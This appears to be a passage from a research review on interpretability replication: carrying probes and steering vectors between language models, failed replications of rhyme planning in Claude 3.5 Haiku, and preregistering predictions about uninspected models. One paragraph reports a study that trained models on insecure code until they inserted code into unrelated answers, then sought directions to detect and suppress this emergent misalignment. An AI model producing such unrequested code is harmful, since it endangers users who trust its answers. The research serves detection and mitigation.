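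Suppose researchers fit a map using only mathematics problems. These vary little in sentiment, so the source model's activations hardly vary along its sentiment direction. The data then provide little evidence about where the map should send that direction in the target model, and the regression penalty shrinks its image towards zero. Other maps would fit the mathematics problems just as well but send the sentiment direction somewhere else.

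The coverage score measures how much of a direction the map's data can support:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

If the training activations have a total squared variation s along one of their main directions, the regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of any component along that direction. Suppose λ is 1 and a tool has a component of 0.6 along one main direction and 0.8 along another. If s is 99 for the first direction and 0 for the second, the map reduces the first component to 0.594 and the second to 0, so c is about 0.59. Adding prompts that raise s to 9 for the second direction raises its mapped component to 0.72 and c to about 0.93.

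Armstrong and colleagues proved that this shrinkage is the only systematic error if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus noise, on the prompts involved. The angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. With c = 0.9 and κ = 1, the angle is at most 26 degrees. With κ = 2 it could be 61 degrees, and with κ = 3 the formula sets no limit. Coverage alone therefore guarantees little unless it is very high or the pair is a favourable one.

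Coverage tracked recovery fairly well across all pairs, maps and random draws, with rank correlations of 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. But the same coverage score can correspond to different levels of recovery for different tools. A score of about 0.65 went with 43% recovery on ARC and 77% on TruthfulQA.

Lack of data also explains an earlier finding by some of the same researchers that maps between models fail across domains. A map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative value means that the map predicted worse than a constant average would. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47 across them, but a map fitted on eight had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth, so even broad training data was not enough for a kind of prompt the map had never seen.

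### Studies that found less transfer

Earlier results on carrying directions between models had conflicted. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors between models with up to 3 billion parameters, using maps trained on each task's own data. Their success fits the coverage account, since the maps were trained on the relevant activations. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* also reports that simple linear maps can carry steering vectors for concepts.

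*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results even within one family. In one test with Bulgarian and English, steering Gemma-2-2B worked 31% of the time with its own vector, but only 1% with a vector carried from Gemma-2-9B. Vectors for languages that are more common in training data transferred better. The map between the models may have been fitted on little text in the rarer languages, or the smaller model may represent those languages differently.

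The most serious negative result is in Syed's *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated questions. In each model, Syed found a direction that separated the activations before and after this training, and subtracting it reduced the unwanted code. When Syed transferred the directions between models, six of the twelve ordered pairs showed a clear effect. For example, subtracting Qwen's direction from Llama cut the number of affected answers from 79 to 33 out of 115. But in all six pairs, at least one control direction of the same length had at least half as much effect.

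Without the controls, this would have looked like successful transfer. Several differences from the later study could explain the failure:

- Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, far too few to determine a map between spaces with well over a thousand dimensions.
- Any large disturbance may stop a model from inserting code, whereas a random disturbance is unlikely to make it pick more right answers.
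- The carried directions may have been longer than the native ones. Random directions had little effect on Llama when Syed matched them to Llama's own direction, but a large effect when matched to Qwen's carried one.

Syed's result therefore shows that the carried directions had no specific effect in this setup, but it is only weak evidence that the models represent the behaviour differently.

Agarwal (2026) carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports steering success rates of 71.0% with carried directions, 68.0% with the target's own and 65.7% at baseline, but the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. The recovery formula would give (71.0 − 65.7)/(68.0 − 65.7), or 230%, but it is unreliable when the target's own direction has so little effect. Armstrong and colleagues avoided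 this problem by excluding targets whose own tool had too little effect, which removed two of the 11 models on ARC.

Probes and steering vectors may also differ in how well they transfer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred both between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, for truthfulness and sentiment, using maps fitted on neutral text. They mapped steering vectors from the source model to the target. For probes, they used the reverse map, which turns the target's activations into source activations that the source's probe can score.

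The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. The carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that a vector could not have a larger effect just because it was applied more strongly. The gap between probes and vectors may partly come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set before the experiments.

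### From correspondence to prediction

Fitting a map requires the target model's activations, often on thousands of prompts. High recovery then shows that the two models correspond, but the researcher has already inspected the target, so even a perfect result on all 110 pairs would be a retrospective comparison. To make a cross-model prediction, the researcher would have to state, before anyone ran the target, how well a tool will transfer to it.

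The coverage score is a good basis for such a prediction because it depends almost entirely on the source. The target affects it only through λ, which Armstrong and colleagues chose by checking how well the map fitted the target's activations. A researcher could instead take λ from earlier pairs, compute the coverage for a twelfth model without running that model, and use the results for the first 11 to estimate recovery from that coverage.

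With the full set of task prompts, the forecast for TruthfulQA would be about 98%. It would probably be right, but so would a forecast that ignored coverage and averaged the earlier results. For a given map, coverage mostly did not predict which pairs of models would do better. The main exception was ARC with task prompts, where larger source models had both higher coverage and higher recovery.

Coverage is more useful for predicting which map will work best in a new model. Armstrong and colleagues' results include a case where simpler rules fail.

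| Prompts added to the general map | Coverage on ARC | Recovery on ARC | Coverage on TruthfulQA | Recovery on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions from each of the two test sets | 0.65 | 43% | 0.77 | 90% |
| A much larger set from OpenBookQA and MMLU | 0.77 | 73% | 0.73 | 82% |

The larger set worked better on ARC, and the ten questions worked better on TruthfulQA. Coverage gives the right order for both, whereas size gives the wrong order for TruthfulQA and relevance gives the wrong order for ARC. Nobody predicted this reversal, but a researcher could now predict that it will appear in a model outside the original 11. They would need to average over several sources and several draws of the ten questions, because the average recovery on ARC ranged from 14% to 65% depending on the draw. They would also have to say in advance what happens if the new model's own correctness direction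 doesn't work.

Forecasting which models will be good targets would require an estimate of κ, and nobody has shown how to get one without the target's activations. Armstrong and colleagues have another measure that works somewhat better than coverage for comparing pairs of models. They insert the mapped activations into the target and record how much its next-token predictions change. On ARC, smaller changes went with higher recovery (a rank correlation of −0.64). The measure requires running the target and intervening on it, so it can only support a prediction about the tool made after the researcher has examined how well the two models correspond.

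The choice of the new model also affects how hard the test is. All 11 models are transformers trained to follow instructions, and by Bosch and colleagues' argument they align because they have so much in common. A Mamba model, or one trained mostly on text in a language the others rarely saw, would therefore be a much harder test than another Llama.

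## Replications that failed or succeeded only in part

Researchers found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line that will end with it. Several groups have tried to repeat this finding in other language models, with mixed results.

### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a rhyme at the last word, or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

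Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, rather than reconstructing the activations it reads. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts what those features add to the outputs of later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well.

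The strongest evidence for planning came from intervening at different positions. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features for planned words and injected one for "green" from another poem, one token at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such features in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

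The model and its transcoder are proprietary, so every outside replication of the experiment has had to replace both.

### Three claims, tested on small models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, split the finding into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

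Jacopin tested them on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, in seven combinations of model, open transcoder and rhyme. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for another, at each position in turn and at eight strengths, then measured the probability of the injected word as the next token.

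The first claim held in all seven settings, but the effective position was the last token of the prompt in six and the token before it in the seventh. The effect was large enough to change the generated text in only two settings, where the injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In the other five, the word's probability stayed below 0.01.

This success is weak evidence for planning, because we would also expect it if the model were improvising. The model computes the next token at the last position, so anything injected there has the most direct route to the output. Jacopin checked this by injecting ten random features in each of three settings. All ten in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3-0.6B raised the probability of their own favoured token most when injected at the last position. The rhyme features had much larger effects than the random ones in Gemma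 and Llama, but the position where they worked best was not unusual.

The second claim failed in every setting, because intervening at a newline did not change the probability of the injected word at any of the eight strengths. To test the third claim, Jacopin counted the active features whose output pointed towards the coming rhyme. Their share was lower at newlines than at mid-line tokens in four settings, and higher by less than 0.1 percentage points in three.

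These prompts left the model only one word to write, so it had little to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompt at the newline before the last line, intervened there, and let the model write the whole line. In Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

By Jacopin's preregistered measure, 38 of the 720 lines ended with the injected rhyme, compared with 21 without intervention. That measure also counts lines that end in "around" itself. Without those, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin also reports stricter counts in which the intervention seems to reduce the injected rhyme, but these exclude lines with "around" before the last word, which removes almost all the steered lines.

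All these tests depend on having found the right features, so Jacopin also tried activation patching, which does not. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme differed. When all of Gemma's activations at the newline after that word were copied from one poem to the other, Gemma used the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

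Gemma ended only about 30% of these lines with the poem's own rhyme, so even transferring the complete plan might not have produced a rate near 70%. But 0.9% is still far below the rate one would expect if the newline held the plan. The activations at the newline differed between the paired poems, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but Gemma did not use it to choose the rhyme.

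### The same patch in larger models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, carried out a similar test on 14 models from three families. They used five pairs of opening lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from one line to the other, across all layers, and counted how often the model's second line took the other rhyme. The results for seven of the models show the pattern:

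| Model | Rhyme moved by patching the last word | Rhyme moved by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The newline mattered only in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched this model one layer at a time, the effect of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 while the effect of the newline rose. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. Copying only the rhyme information that passed through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for the best single layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines, but the difference between 67% and 0% to 7% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

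The first column is a positive control, a check that the test can detect an effect where one should exist. The rhyme depends on the last word, so patching that word should change the rhyme. It did in Llama-3 1B, which makes the failure at the newline informative. Neither patch had much effect in Qwen3-0.6B, so the result provides little evidence about where that model would keep a plan.

Ma and Rui also trained probes to read the coming rhyme from the newline. The probes worked in the largest model of each family, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the newline had almost no effect. A study that relied on probes would have reported a successful replication in both.

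*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with steering vectors in 23 open models. They subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, and added the difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so two groups using different methods agree about Gemma 3 27B.

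Even these two models match Claude only partly. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that stood for particular words. When Maar and colleagues steered between the rhyming words "light" and "night" at the newline, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Changing the rhyme itself was easier, so the newline in these models seems to hold the sound of the ending more reliably than the word.

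### What grows with scale

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of the planned word causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and also shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

The clearest evidence is of planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed, and its features for "accountant" contributed to that output.

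Planning for rhymes was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly strong effect given that they rhymed correctly in only about 60% of ordinary couplets. But the earlier words in the line did not lead up to the new rhyme. With steering still on, the model was about as likely to reach that rhyme from the line it had written under steering as from its original line.

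The circuit described in the study is closer to looking up the rhyme than to planning a line. As the model nears the end of the second line, features that mark this point make it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound. The study reproduced only the forward half of rhyme planning in Qwen3, though Jacopin cites it as having reproduced rhyme planning.

This fits Ma and Rui's results. Across the six Qwen3 models, the first line's last word gains control over the rhyme as the models get larger. The effect of patching that word rises from 1% to 15%, 42%, 53%, 63% and 76%, while the effect of patching the newline never exceeds 7%. The planning site seen in Claude does not appear at any size tested.

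Maar and colleagues are more willing to speak of planning, which they call a universal mechanism in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They took the second lines that each model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have hinted at the rhyme. The two tests measure different things, since a line can hint at its rhyme even when the steered line does so no better than the original. The broad prediction that the end of the first line influences the rest of the couplet has done well, but the narrower one about the newline has failed in most models.

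### Weighing the explanations

Jacopin's models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku is likely to be. Size probably matters, since Gemma-3-27B has the newline site and the smaller Gemma 3 models do not. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B lacks the site despite having more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, and Gemma 2 9B has the site while the larger Gemma-3-12B does not.

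Differences in tokenization might also play a part. Gemma treats the comma and the newline at the end of a line as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them into one. A separate newline token could be a convenient place to store a plan. But having this token is not sufficient, because the smaller Gemma 3 models have it too.

Jacopin's tools were also weaker. The widest open transcoder in Jacopin's tests had 2.5 million features, while Lindsey and colleagues' had 30 million. Results varied greatly with details of the setup. In one setting with Qwen3-0.6B, after a single injected feature was replaced, the target word's probability rose by a factor of 33,860 instead of 3.5, but still reached only 0.009.

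How features are found may matter more than how many are used. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the last word of a finished line to the features that had led to it. Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors resemble rhyming words. Such a search favours features that make the model produce a word immediately and could miss a feature that represents a word for later use. In all seven settings, Jacopin's features were inactive at the last token, where the intervention was expected to work best, so suppressing them there removed nothing the model was using.

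Patching avoids both problems because it replaces the activations without using features. It found nothing at the newline in Gemma 2 2B or in Llama-3 1B, where the positive control worked. So weak transcoders are not a good explanation of the failure in these two models.

Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered the model. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's settings, so a replication that tried only one value could have missed an effect. But Jacopin tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100, and steering at the newline failed at all of them, so the omission probably does not explain the result either.

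### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Running Jacopin's feature search on Gemma-3-27B would help to show how strong the evidence from the small models is. Patching and steering both show that the newline controls the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. If intervening at the newline on features found by Jacopin's method also redirects the rhyme, the method can detect such a site, and its failures in the small models are evidence that they lack one. If it doesn't, those failures are weak evidence, leaving only the patching results to show whether the small models have such a site.

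A different prediction would separate the effect of size from other causes. Researchers could choose a model family that nobody has patched in this way, with members both smaller and much larger than 27 billion parameters. They might count the newline site as present if patching it changes the rhyme in at least 30% of lines, and exclude any model in which patching the last word changes the rhyme in fewer than 50%. If the site depends on size, the largest model should have it and the smallest should not. If it depends on something specific to how Google trains Gemma, the largest model would probably lack it too.

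Neither test shows whether Qwen models plan their rhymes or only retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of the line. If planning grows with scale, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, the words a sufficiently large Qwen model writes under steering should make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words do. If the model only retrieves the sound, both sets of words should lead to the new rhyme about equally well at any model size. The results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are slightly more consistent with planning, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

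### Two detectors of faked speech

An audit of two audio models shows more broadly what can go wrong. AASIST and SSL-AASIST both classify speech as real or faked. They share the design of their later layers and their labelled training data, but AASIST processes sound with 70 fixed frequency filters, while SSL-AASIST uses a pretrained speech model with about 300 million parameters. The audit examined the same nine questions for both.

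Three findings held in both models. One was that adding a single direction to the activations for real speech could make the model classify it as faked. A fourth finding, that small, deliberately chosen changes to real speech easily make the model call it faked, held for both models on a new set of recordings. On recordings like those in the training data, however, SSL-AASIST was much harder to fool than AASIST. Three other findings reversed, including the reason the models did badly on the new recordings. Moving the threshold for calling speech faked removed 85% of SSL-AASIST's errors, so its internal scores still separated the two classes well. The same change removed only 23% of AASIST's errors, because the network's representation of the difference between real and faked speech had itself degraded.

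The last two questions did not make sense for the second model, SSL-AASIST. One was which sound frequencies carry the evidence of a fake. AASIST has units that correspond to particular frequency bands, but SSL-AASIST does not. A prediction about those units would be neither right nor wrong for SSL-AASIST unless the researcher had said what would count as the corresponding structure.

The audit's figure of three out of nine can't be used to estimate how often findings transfer, because the audit covered only two models, its nine questions weren't a random sample from a larger set, and several of the SSL-AASIST results come from a single seed. The audit does show how easily a result from one network can be mistaken for a general rule. One component supplied 29% of the difference between the scores for real and faked speech in AASIST, but the corresponding component in SSL-AASIST supplied 6.8%.

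### A detector retrained with new seeds

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models that look for misuse in workplace activity logs by flagging days that they predict badly. To test whether certain SAE features explain a flag, Angdembay removed those features and compared the resulting change in the model's loss with the change from a control edit. The control edit is as similar as possible to the removal but leaves the features' readings intact.

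Which edit is "most similar" depends on how much weight the researcher gives to a change in each coordinate of the activations. Angdembay's tipping radius estimates how far those weights would have to move before the apparent effect of the features vanished:

r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the effect of the removal minus that of the control, and c lists how fast θ changes with the logarithm of each weight. A small radius means the result is fragile.

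In a detector trained from one seed, the radius was small for days when removing the features had a measurable effect. Angdembay then trained three more detectors with new seeds and applied a rule declared in advance. The median radius had to be no more than 0.5 across at least ten such days, and three further predictions had to hold. One seed met the rule. The other two had only three to nine days with a measurable effect, so Angdembay classed them as uninformative.

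One seed succeeded and the other two were uninformative. Calling this one success in three would be misleading because the uninformative seeds do not contradict the claim about fragility. Leaving them out would also be misleading, since they show that the features' effects are often too small for the test. Allowing "uninformative" results can also make it impossible for a claim to fail, so researchers should say beforehand how many such results would make them narrow the claim to the detectors in which the effect is measurable.

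The study also gives some idea of how much two honest researchers might disagree about the same network. In most of the runs, switching between two standard ways of weighting the coordinates changed the size of the effect by 1% to 46% but never its sign. Much smaller changes could erase or reverse the effect, but only when Angdembay chose them knowing the outcome.

### Running the original code again

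AI agents can now run a paper's code automatically, which makes it easier to check whether the code produces the reported numbers. Such checks would catch some of the problems Jacopin describes. For example, a change in software versions moved a headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same model weights.

Rerunning the earlier code would not have exposed another error. That code passed activations from the wrong place in the network to the transcoder, so three rhyme features in Gemma appeared to be active at the last token, with strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the right input, all three were exactly zero. Jacopin found the mistake by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the layer's output, which it could do only when it received the right activations. An automated replication therefore needs to include checks that were not part of the original study, and even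 a perfect one provides no evidence about a second model.

### Sorting failed replications

A failed replication can mean at least four different things:

| Kind of failure | Evidence that points to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was false | The original test fails on the original model once someone corrects an error in it | Active rhyme features at the last token of Gemma 2 2B |
| The claim has a boundary | The test works on the new model but does not find the structure | A rhyme plan at the newline in Llama-3.1-70B |
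| The tool failed | The test cannot detect effects in the new model, or misses one that another method finds | Two of the three new detector seeds |
| The test differed from the original | Different tests give different answers about the same model | Probing and patching at the newline in Qwen3-32B |

It makes sense to start with the last two rows, because a bad tool or a changed test can produce a failure whether or not the claim is true. A positive control on the new model can reveal an insensitive tool. To find out whether a changed test matters, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same model, preferably the one where the structure was first found. Only Anthropic can run this comparison on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

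Once the test and the tool have passed, which of the first two rows applies depends on the scope of the claim. The failure in Llama-3.1-70B refutes the claim that all large language models plan their rhymes at the newline, but not the original claim about Claude. It is harder to describe which models have the planning site. Neither "models above a certain size" nor "Gemma models above a certain size" fits the results, since Gemma 2 9B has the site and Gemma-3-12B lacks it. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B.

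## How to register and score a prediction about an uninspected model

When a replication fails, researchers often disagree about choices they could have written down beforehand, such as which models the claim covers or how strong the effect has to be. A preregistration is a dated public record of those choices, made before anyone sees the data.

The two-head account of copying is a convenient example, because it implies that one-layer transformers cannot form induction heads, while deeper ones should learn them from ordinary text. Suppose three research groups each plan to train four transformers, with 1, 2, 6 and 12 layers, on a corpus of their own. They make the one-layer models wide, so that these have more parameters than the two-layer ones. Before any of the 12 models exists, a researcher could register this prediction:

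| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Transformers with standard attention and no convolutions, trained on at least 10 billion tokens of text. The test covers all 12 models |
| Correspondence criterion | At a repeated token, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and the model copies worse without such heads. Their number and layer do not matter |
| Measure | On 1,000 sequences of 25 to 100 random tokens, each repeated once: (a) each head's average attention to the right token, and (b) how much the loss on the second copy rises, beyond any rise on the first, after removing all heads that pass on (a) |
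| Pass mark | At least one head with 0.4 of its attention on the right token, and an extra rise in loss of at least 0.5 |
| Refuting result | Any one-layer model passes, or two or more of the nine deeper models fail |
| Instrument checks | The code finds heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small, finds none in a copy with random weights, and can reproduce each new model's output from the recorded activations |
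| Forecasts | The claim gives a probability of 0.95 for the nine deeper models and 0.05 for the three one-layer models. The rival gives 0.95 for all 12 |
| Reporting rule | All 12 results appear within six months. A model that fails a check is unscoreable, and more than two such models mean no verdict |

The thresholds are only examples. Researchers registering a real prediction would set them by running a pilot on models that have already been examined, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

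### What each part prevents

Without a stated population, a researcher could measure 20 models and report only the 12 that passed. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address a similar problem, which is that researchers who label data with a language model can keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. Under the proposed protocol, they register the whole analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release, including awkward cases such as a new model family or a model that gives too many unusable answers.

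The population in the table excludes models with convolutions because a short convolution can help a one-layer transformer learn induction. The one-layer models are wider because, if they were also the smallest models, their lack of induction heads could be due to size.

The correspondence criterion must specify what kind of claim is being tested. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity*, an online set of criteria, uses the example of calling a head in GPT-2 small a "name-mover". This could mean that the head's activations affect the answer, that the head carries out one step of an algorithm, or that its job is to identify and copy the right name. Each reading needs different evidence. The criterion for the 12 models covers what the heads attend to and what happens without them. It does not test whether they read a record from a previous-token head, so only the one-layer models provide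 evidence about that part of the account.

The choice of measure can decide the result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely people would share posts on social media. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100%, because few posts get that many. Predicting the number of re-posts from the same data gave an R² of about 35%. A researcher who had tried both could have published only the first result. In the induction example, the sequences vary in length so that a head that always looks back a fixed distance cannot pass. Subtracting the rise in loss on the first copy avoids counting general damage as a loss of copying.

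A pass mark should also come with the probability of meeting it by chance. *Natural Ungrokking* predicted that a rule would weaken steadily as the researchers removed more of its support from the training data, and the four conditions came out in exactly the predicted order. The paper notes that this would happen by chance one time in 24.

The researcher states in advance which results would refute the account, to avoid explaining away every miss. A single one-layer model with an induction head would contradict it, but a deeper model could lack one for an unrelated reason, such as a bad training run. If each of the nine deeper models independently has a 5% chance of this, two or more will lack one only about 7% of the time.

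Instrument checks must not depend on whether the prediction is true. Requiring that each model can copy repeated text before searching it for induction heads, which do this copying, would exclude the models that lack them. The checks in the table only establish that the code can detect such heads and reads the right activations.

The reporting rule covers the wording of the conclusion as well as the numbers. For example, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) set the wording for three possible outcomes before its main comparison and ruled out later exclusions. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* calls a preregistration "a plan, not a prison", and researchers can still change their plans if they log each change with its date and reason.

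### How unseen the model is

The Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry, also grades existing data by who has seen them. A similar scale works for models.

| Status of the model | Example | What could still bias the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | The 12 transformers above | Choosing which training runs to finish or release |
| Trained, but unread by anyone | Three extra seeds that the researchers behind *Natural Ungrokking* trained and set aside | Knowing how closely related models turned out |
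| Public, but unread by the authors | An open model whose heads other people may have measured | Papers, conversations and AI assistants |
| Already described by others | GPT-2 small | The answer itself |

Models in the last row have already been inspected, so a "prediction" about them is a retrospective comparison, even if the people making it have not read the relevant paper. These models are still useful for pilots and instrument checks.

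It is easy to place a model too high on this scale. Thomas and colleagues registered a test of their own protocol on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. It had probably finished training before the registration, and its developer had probably tested it, so it belongs in the second row at best, even though they write that the later models did not exist when they registered.

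The test was still good because the researchers had no access to the model. Seven combinations of prompt and settings had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Across the 20 models in the study, about 73% of such false results did not recur in the next release.

The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days, but that counts models from four companies that mostly do not publish their weights. Interpretability researchers usually need the weights, so they may have to wait longer or arrange for someone to train new models.

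### Leaks through papers and AI assistants

Researchers should use what they know about other models, but must not use what anyone has found inside the target. This distinction is hard to apply when the models are closely related. Someone who has read about a base model's attention heads knows a lot about its fine-tuned versions, so a registration should list what the researchers have read about the whole model family.

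An AI assistant can leak the answer without the researcher noticing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches a forecasting model through its inputs from information stored in its weights. For an assistant, the first comes from web searches and the second from training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the second kind in economics. A language model trained on commentary from 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from a central bank's 2021 statement. Similarly, an assistant that suggests looking for a copying head in layer 9 of an open model may have been trained on a paper that found one there. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks take many forms and make good forecasting results hard to trust.

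A good forecast from an assistant does not prove a leak, however. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can tell which of two research ideas will work better, and included 35 ideas from never-public projects. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving a model the results of earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes of new ones by 0.27.

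An AI assistant could serve as the rival forecaster who knows a new model's architecture and training data but not the proposed mechanism. This works best for new claims, since current assistants already know about established mechanisms such as induction heads.

Several precautions reduce the risk of leaks:

- Choose a target model released after the assistant's training data end, and turn off web search.
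- Save the conversations and publish them with the results.
- Give the assistant only the target's name and ask what its heads do. *Reading or Remembering?* uses a similar probe, which gives a model only a date and asks for an outcome it could know only from later text.
- Keep the target's weights off any machine where a coding agent writes the measurement code, because the agent might load the model to test its work.

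### Who can vouch for the date

Many studies that describe themselves as preregistered rely on dates in the researchers' own files. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its preregistration "self-asserted" because the only evidence of its date was a commit in a private repository. Academia Stack Exchange users point out that anyone can set the date of a commit in Git, the usual version-control program. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists the file times of its 16 planning documents but acknowledges that depositing them later cannot prove when they were written.

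A third party can vouch for a plan's date without seeing the plan. The researcher registers a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its study files with OSF at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026. The files are now public, so readers can check that the plan matches its hash. For changes between those points, readers still depend on private records. OpenTimestamps, which Todd describes, is a free alternative that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain.

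Even a perfect timestamp doesn't show that the researcher hadn't already inspected the model, or that they made only one prediction. Someone could timestamp one file predicting that a head is present and another predicting that it is absent, then reveal whichever was right. This is riskier on a public registry such as OSF, which lets researchers hide a registration for up to four years but then publishes it. If they withdraw the registration, a public notice remains.

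Technical barriers can help ensure that a prediction is registered before it is tested. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, the code refused to open the sealed test data until the researchers had committed the registration. But the researchers also controlled the code, so it would be more convincing if other people held the model. In the induction example, the three groups could withhold the weights until the registration is on OSF.

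### Earlier preregistration in machine learning

Medicine and psychology adopted preregistration well before machine learning did. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed preregistration questions for different kinds of language-processing study and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers judge a plan before the results exist. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) examined the case for and against preregistration. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reported that the workshops drew few submissions and that AI venues still did not require preregistration.

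Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage form, with one part to complete before training a model and the other before testing it. They watched six doctoral students use it. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which could have biased the final result. Evidently, people can fill in the form without understanding why they should use the test data only once.

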